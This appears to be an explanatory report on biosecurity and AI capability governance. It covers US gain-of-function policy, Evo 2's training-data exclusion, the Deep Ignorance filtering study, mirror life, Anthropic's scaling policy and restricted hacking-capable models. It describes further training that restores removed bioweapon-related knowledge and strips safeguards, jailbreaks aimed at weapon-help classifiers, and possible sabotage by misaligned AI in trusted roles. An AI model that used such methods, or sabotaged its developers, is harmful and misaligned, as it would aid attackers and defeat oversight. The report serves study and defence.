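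In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began requiring a special review before funding proposals to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy combined this review with the rules for other research that could easily be misused. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

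NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) followed in June with orders to end or suspend dangerous gain-of-function projects. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the resulting dispute, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis. The science office missed its deadline, and Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as seeing no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late, and the researchers had to wait until then for a review process.

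The United States Government (2026) now defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes instead of by a list of pathogens. The outcomes are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, making it spread more easily, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy applies to federally funded research and bans experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes and could also seriously harm society.

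If an experiment only might lead to such an outcome, the government can still fund it after a review:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the proposal could fall under the definitions. If so, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
2. If a funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and change the experiment so that it will not produce a banned outcome.
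3. A single independent board for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides. In emergencies the board has 30 days.
4. During the project, the institution's committee checks the work at least once a year. If the research may have crossed into the banned category, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations stating that a proposal raises no concern. Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, but institutions that also receive federal money must report it.

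Some scientists who favour tighter control are unhappy with the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for it, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. The ban applies to research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote asks reviewers to weigh these against the possible benefit for new medicines. Whether an experiment is banned therefore depends partly on the reviewers' judgement, which a ban is supposed to make unnecessary.

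NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* keeps projects suspended until the review board exists and the agencies have published their guidance. Counting from the policy's official date of 20 July 2026, the board was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage gives the agencies until mid-January 2027.

Most AI work in biology falls outside these rules:

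| Work | Federal funding under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory work that seeks a banned outcome or has a substantial risk of one | Prohibited |
| Laboratory work that might lead to a banned outcome | Allowed after review by the independent board |
| Making an organism that an AI model designed | Same rules as for any other laboratory work |
| Purely computational work, including software that designs new agents | Not prohibited, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern" |

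A federally funded researcher may therefore train a model that can design viruses, and the restrictions begin when someone plans to make such a virus. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology. For now, developers of biological models mostly decide for themselves what the models should be able to do.

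### What Evo 2 was not taught

The best-known example of such a decision involves Evo 2, a model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, and it can write new sequences. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, introduced the model in February 2025. According to NVIDIA, which helped develop it, Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters.

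Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. They kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They did this to reduce misuse, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. The exclusion appeared to work, because when the developers asked Evo 2 for the sequences of human viruses, it produced only random DNA.

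That test applies to the model as published. But Evo 2's weights are open, so users can train it further on virus sequences from public databases. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore examined the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version before and after additional training. The additional training could restore part of the missing ability, so the exclusion is less durable than the first test suggested. Leaving out the data still makes misuse harder for people who lack the skill to retrain a model, but it does little to stop those who have it.

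In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford and the Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2, reported that Evo models had designed complete, working bacteriophage genomes. The team made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced viable viruses. It started from a small, well-studied bacteriophage and tested the designs on harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*. The models' original training data contained no eukaryotic viruses. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls such experiments a warning sign of what AI could later make possible.

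These precautions depended on the researchers' choice of virus, and another group could choose differently. But only about one design in 20 worked, so the team still had to make and test the designs in a laboratory. Controls could therefore be applied after a virus is designed but before it is made. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and many scientists asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records.

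### Filtering a language model's reading

A chatbot might also help someone make a biological weapon by explaining published science they don't understand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could prevent this by removing such science from the training text. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), some with the full text and some with filtered versions.

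The filter had up to two stages. First, a program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. This flagged about 8.4% of the main training set. A small AI classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled examples, could then check the flagged documents so that those classified as harmless were kept. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

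To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

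The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after ordinary training. In earlier studies, such safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid this safeguard, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

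This result is stronger than the one for Evo 2, but the two studies used different kinds of model and different tests. The attack on the filtered models also used fairly little computing power, taking about 17 hours on two specialised processors. An attacker with more data and computing power could achieve more.

Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions well when given the relevant scientific abstract, and a model with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little if the user could have found the same text directly, though this is less reassuring when the user needs help to understand it.

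The researchers also tried training models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the missing knowledge even harder to restore. This brought no clear benefit, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The models in the study were too small to show whether a frontier model could infer missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data. A written quiz also does not measure laboratory skill, which other researchers have tested in a trial with novices.

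### What exclusion costs, and who should have access

Research on dangerous pathogens also produces vaccines, drugs and early warnings of epidemics. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' fears that the new US policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The government has suspended tuberculosis projects, even though tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an accident would be unlikely to start a pandemic. It has also halted some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

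Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, replies that critics confuse studying dangerous viruses with creating new ones. He thinks scientists have a duty to study natural viruses, which are already killing people. But he challenges his opponents to name one case in which making a pathogen more dangerous helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. This is a serious answer to defenders of the H5N1 experiments, but it does not help the tuberculosis researchers if the policy's broad wording covers their work too.

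It also does not justify the exclusion in Evo 2, which covers natural viruses as well as enhanced ones. A researcher who wants to know which mutations might help an influenza virus escape a vaccine will get little help from the published model. The drawbacks of filtering a language model are harder to judge. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in the final stage of training, it restored nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged, so a word list alone removes a lot of harmless science. They also left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of general knowledge, because these subjects overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. Their finding that the models lost no general ability therefore does not cover the fields whose specialists are most likely to miss the deleted text.

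A model with gaps in its training data can still be useful for biosecurity. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) applied Evo 2 to metagenomic data, the mixed DNA of all the organisms in a sample. The researchers chose Evo 2 partly because it is open and they could examine its internal workings, so the gap in its training data hindered this work less than closing the model would have.

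Graded access is meant to give vaccine researchers hazardous knowledge while keeping it from attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave this knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. Filtered models can still use hazardous text supplied to them, which is otherwise a weakness but would be useful here. This works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, since users of an open model can supply any text they like.

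The same idea could apply to data. Most biological data would remain public, and vetted scientists would use the most hazardous data on secure computers. This would work best for unpublished results, because no one can recall the virus sequences already in public databases. Someone would also have to decide which scientists qualify. If the vetting favours large institutions in rich countries, it could exclude laboratories in the places where new outbreaks often begin.

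### Mirror life

Scientists asked their colleagues not to develop the ability to create mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. The proteins in every known organism consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

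In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, described this danger in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and the scientists expected it to take at least a decade. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

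As at Asilomar, some of the people asking for restraint were giving up their own plans. They also acted before anyone had built what they feared, so no company or patient depended on it.

The US government adopted part of their recommendation in July 2026. A footnote to the new policy includes the creation of mirror organisms in the first of the policy's seven banned outcomes, so federal agencies may not fund such work. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed this as consistent with what many of the article's signatories had in mind. According to 虎嗅网, no government has yet banned mirror life by law, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is right at this stage.

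The hardest cases are intermediate steps. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could produce mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. The policy clearly denies funding to a researcher who sets out to make the bacterium, but it does not specify how much of the necessary machinery a researcher may build for other purposes.

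## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Unlike biologists, who can usually name the experiments they want to forbid, AI developers mostly find out what a model can do after training it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore tied its limits to test results in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the policy the first framework of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. For more than two years, Anthropic promised to stop training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a much narrower one.

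### The if-then rule of 2023

The original policy set capability thresholds. If a model reached one, Anthropic could not continue training it, or could not release it, until the matching safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2023) aimed the rule at catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

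| Level in 2023 | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to add much to a search engine | Protection against opportunistic theft, training to refuse harmful requests, rules for users |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or succeeds at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help |
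| ASL-4 | Left undefined, with a promise to define it before training an ASL-3 model | Left undefined |

Anthropic needed the safeguards against theft before it could train a model at that level, because a thief can retrain a stolen model to stop refusing requests. It did not need the safeguards against misuse by customers or staff until it was ready to put the model to use.

Anthropic also needed to detect a dangerous ability before a training run went past it. It planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from the danger. For example, if the danger began at 60 units of effective compute, the warning would begin at 10. A test at 9 units would find nothing, but the next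 test, at 36, would give the warning before the model reached 60. With only a threefold margin, the warning would begin at 20, so a test at 19 would find nothing and the next one, at 76, would come too late.

After a warning, the policy prescribed the following:

1. If the next level's protections against theft were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write better tests, update the policy and resume.
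3. If the model really was close to the danger, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and installed its protections.
4. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. But the policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe.

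Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin after the policy's first year. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in October 2024. One round of tests was three days late, some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. Nobody had a method for predicting the margin with confidence. Version 2.0 therefore replaced it with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else apply the stronger safeguards. It also extended the three-month interval between tests to six months.

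### Claude Opus 4 reaches level 3

Anthropic first used this part of the policy in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the relevant threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like "material uplift", "significantly assist" does not specify how much help counts.

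The preparations began with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic judged that model to be far enough below the threshold for level 2 to suffice, but it had improved at tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. The company expected later models to come close to the threshold and decided to have level 3 ready for the next top model, whether or not that model needed it.

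Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these substitute tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. It also used software tools more effectively and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to misuse it. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, had improved less. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under level 2 and Opus 4 under level 3.

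Anthropic was still investigating whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for level 3 safeguards when it released the model. It had ruled out the need for level 4 but could not rule out the need for level 3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that this uncertainty was enough to require the stronger safeguards under the rule then in force. Testing takes longer as a model gets closer to a threshold, so waiting for an answer would have meant either delaying the release or releasing the model with the weaker safeguards. Anthropic also wanted practice in running the new safeguards before they became essential.

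The safeguards against misuse focused on "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections across a whole subject. A single leaked fact matters less, because making a weapon takes many steps over a long time and an attacker would need help repeatedly. Anthropic's main defence was a pair of AI models, called classifiers, that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. To train them, the company described which uses were forbidden, which were clearly acceptable and which fell in between, and had an AI model write examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

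Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic added slower but more accurate monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a procedure for closing newly found gaps within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need for the blocked material could apply for exemptions.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Any employee who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. A more experimental measure limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and only one megabyte can leave each second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and not yet strict enough to make theft very difficult.

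These measures were not meant to stop spies from a capable state or employees authorised to access the systems that hold the weights. In version 2.2 of the policy, issued in the same month as the release, Anthropic had removed all such employees from the threats the standard covered. It argued that a weapons attack through Claude was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. Two months earlier, it had dropped its promise to define each level before training models at the level below. A forum post from that May, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening the policy as the rules began to matter. The argument about theft is reasonable for this danger, but Anthropic lowered the standard shortly before declaring that it had been met.

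The rule still produced safeguards that the company probably would not have had otherwise. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on this one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the rule with the strength of the company's defences against jailbreaks. Those defences needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment made it harder for them to refuse. He is less sure that the result was worth so much effort, and thinks the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from ordinary security work.

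The Opus 4 decision tested only the easier part of the policy, because the safeguards were ready when the model was and Anthropic could follow the rule without stopping anything.

### Results that settle nothing

Anthropic had hoped it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. But more than nine months after releasing Opus 4, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the model's biological risk was high, although it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low.

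Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run. Passing them does not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, and Anthropic calls this uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

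The thresholds for automated AI research caused similar trouble. One of them, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In a trial report on the risk of a model sabotaging its developer, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Opus 4 was below this threshold, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report. In February 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 even though the policy did not strictly require one.

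Subjective judgements are risky when much depends on the answer. If Anthropic had declared that a model was over one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required safeguards the company did not have, so it would have had to pause or slow down. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He cites the pressure as a reason to remove the automatic requirement to pause or slow down, so that staff can report risks more honestly. It is equally a reason to keep the requirement and give the judgement to someone whose employer would not suffer from a pause or slowdown.

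### Version 3: separate plans for the company and the industry

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. To illustrate the last point, it cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

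Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

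Instead, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises the thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1): significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep the level 3 safeguards or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
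| Novel weapons (CB-2): a substitute for the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need, with possible harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, with much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI in important roles: trusted systems with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not sabotage anything in a way that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
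| Automated research: replacing or dramatically accelerating top research teams | Research new kinds of security, log all critical development work, test alignment, get an outside review | Make strong arguments about state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the research threshold. The first is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly a major cause and further acceleration likely.

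"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If developers normally gain a factor of 3 each year from more computation and another factor of 3 from better methods, a year's progress is a factor of 9. At double the rate, one year brings 9 × 9, a factor of 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the pace, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

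Anthropic compares the new rate of progress with the rate it would have expected without much help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at the old factor of 9. AI has then doubled the rate, because a factor of 9 is two years of progress at a factor of 3. The threshold is still not crossed, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic made this explicit in July, reasoning that such a trend might continue at the same speed. The threshold is therefore crossed only when progress visibly accelerates, and automation can come earlier without crossing it if other causes of progress are slowing down.

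Two new kinds of document replace much of the old system. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to find more jailbreaks inside the company than hundreds of outside participants find together. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly but does not promise to stop training if it misses a goal. Karnofsky expects people to work harder toward ambitious but achievable goals than toward impossible ones.

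Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering all its released models and those internal models that add significantly to certain risks. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model over the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that experts would need to judge the risk. Karnofsky thinks this requirement should ideally apply earlier.

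Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, and both require a model that is over the research threshold or soon will be:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
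- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

A model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not greatly speed up AI research would therefore trigger neither promise. Anthropic would apply the safeguards it has planned, and it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but the policy does not oblige it to stop if those safeguards prove inadequate. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and uncertain about one another's safeguards. Karnofsky himself thinks these promises do little more than signal the company's intentions.

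### Would pausing alone lower the risk?

In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic stated that catastrophic risks from other companies' language models did not make such risks acceptable in its own. The current version starts from the total risk that all developers create. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and help the public.

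This is a stronger claim than that a pause would not make the world safe. In a hypothetical example, a careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and its rivals' models add 12 in total. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 14 to 12, which is still far too high, but the pause has helped. The pause raises the total risk only if it causes the rivals to add more than 2 further points, for example because they gain customers and investors or have fewer new safety methods to copy.

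How likely that is depends on several assumptions:

1. *Rivals are close behind.* Otherwise the company could pause for a while and still be ahead. By Amodei's account the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this seems right for a long pause and doubtful for a short one. Anthropic accepts the point, since it still promises to delay when it has a clear lead.
2. *Rivals would not slow down as well.* Karnofsky is confident that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another's pause as an opportunity, though he declines to name them. No frontier developer has yet paused for long enough to find out. OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 was too short to show much.
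3. *Someone else's model would do the same harm.* A terrorist whom Claude turns away can try another chatbot. But a model that Anthropic never trains cannot be stolen from it or escape its control, and its rivals' models carry those dangers whether or not it pauses.
4. *Staying at the frontier makes everyone safer.* There is some evidence for this, because other companies did copy Anthropic's policy and some built similar classifiers for biological weapons. On the other hand, a strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry.
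5. *A pause would not persuade governments to act.* Karnofsky expects that a company pausing today would look "deluded and over-alarmist", because it could not prove the danger. He can imagine future circumstances in which a pause would be the best way to raise the alarm.

Much of the argument is therefore a forecast of how competitors and governments would react, made by a company that earns money if it continues. The forecast may still be right, and if it is, an unconditional promise to pause would be a mistake. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and the marginal-risk test for open models has the same weakness. The new policy guards against this only by requiring Anthropic to admit when the absolute risk is high, explain how it compares itself with competitors, and get the extra approvals.

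### Broken promise or honest correction

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection applies whether or not the new policy is better. If a company can withdraw a promise to stop as soon as keeping it looks burdensome, outsiders have little reason to rely on its next one.

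Karnofsky answers that the policy was always open to revision and that he never regarded a voluntary pause as one of its main goals. The 2023 version did allow changes with the board's approval. He also concedes that people could easily read the policy as a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that. The impression came from the company's own words, since as late as May 2025 it described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

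Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that loosening a commitment is dishonourable. He thinks a change made early and on principle does less damage than one made just before a model's release. Invoking an exception then, he argues, would teach other companies that they can drop such commitments whenever they become inconvenient. One commenter on his post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for getting governments to regulate. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but is uncertain whether the change will do more good than harm. That depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

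By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. Meta's framework included a "critical" level at which development would end. Karnofsky does not believe that such a policy will lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. He hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmaps, and that outsiders will then compare what the companies publish. California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but as of February 2026 Karnofsky saw no law close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

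## Restricted cyber capabilities: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company used its own judgement in April 2026 when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at breaking into software. OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level, and two days later it began releasing the model, with the most advanced hacking functions reserved for selected users.

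### Why attackers and defenders want the same ability

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider do things that the owner never permitted. Such a flaw is called a zero-day if the software's developers do not yet know about it. An exploit is a method of using a flaw to break in. Attackers need both, and so do defenders, who must find a flaw before they can repair it and often build an exploit to check whether the flaw is serious enough to repair first. A test of how well a model finds flaws and builds exploits therefore measures how useful it is to either side.

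An attacker can use a new exploit the same day, while a defender has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. But once everyone has installed the patch, the flaw is useless to all attackers, including those who later get a better model. It therefore matters a lot whether attackers or defenders get the model first.

Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a popular program, and the program's developers can repair 10 a week. If attackers get the model on the same day as the developers, they can use all 100. If the developers get it eight weeks earlier, they will have repaired 80 and left 20. But if users take four weeks to install each repair, they will have installed only the first 40 by then, and attackers can still use the other 60 flaws against some of them. Attackers can learn about 40 of those 60 from the published repairs, as Epoch AI showed with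 GLM-5.3 and Firefox. A head start therefore helps most with software that updates itself quickly and least with equipment that nobody updates.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as a general-purpose language model that is strong in most areas and strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest, since repaired, was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

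Nobody had published these flaws, so the model could not have learned about them during training, which is a common problem with tests of hacking. Anthropic also tested the model on a fixed set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost never produced a working exploit from them, while Mythos Preview did so routinely.

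Anthropic worried more about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one. Combining them matters because modern systems have several layers of protection, so a single flaw is seldom enough. AISI's tests also showed an unusually large advance in hacking ability.

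Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

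The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement that Anthropic thought the software industry as a whole needed time to prepare. By his account, the company expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The restriction was meant to give defenders time to repair flaws, so its success depends on how many they repaired in that time.

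The published figures show only part of the restriction's effect. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is about 200 per partner in eight weeks, in addition to the thousands of zero-days that Anthropic had found itself. But the total includes flaws whether or not anyone has repaired them, and unrepaired flaws are still dangerous. Anthropic also has an interest in the programme looking successful. As with GPT-2, nobody can count the attacks that the restriction prevented.

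In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It also limited the later models Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations, though it said it aimed to open Mythos 5 more widely. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that even vetted users lost access to Mythos 5 for a time, and that Anthropic then restored it for a set of US organisations with the US government's approval, announcing that export controls had been lifted. The government therefore also had a say in which defenders got access first.

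### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High capability threshold if it would significantly increase existing risks of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it would create a real risk of such harm coming about in a new way, with "no ready precedent".

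| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the engineering of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
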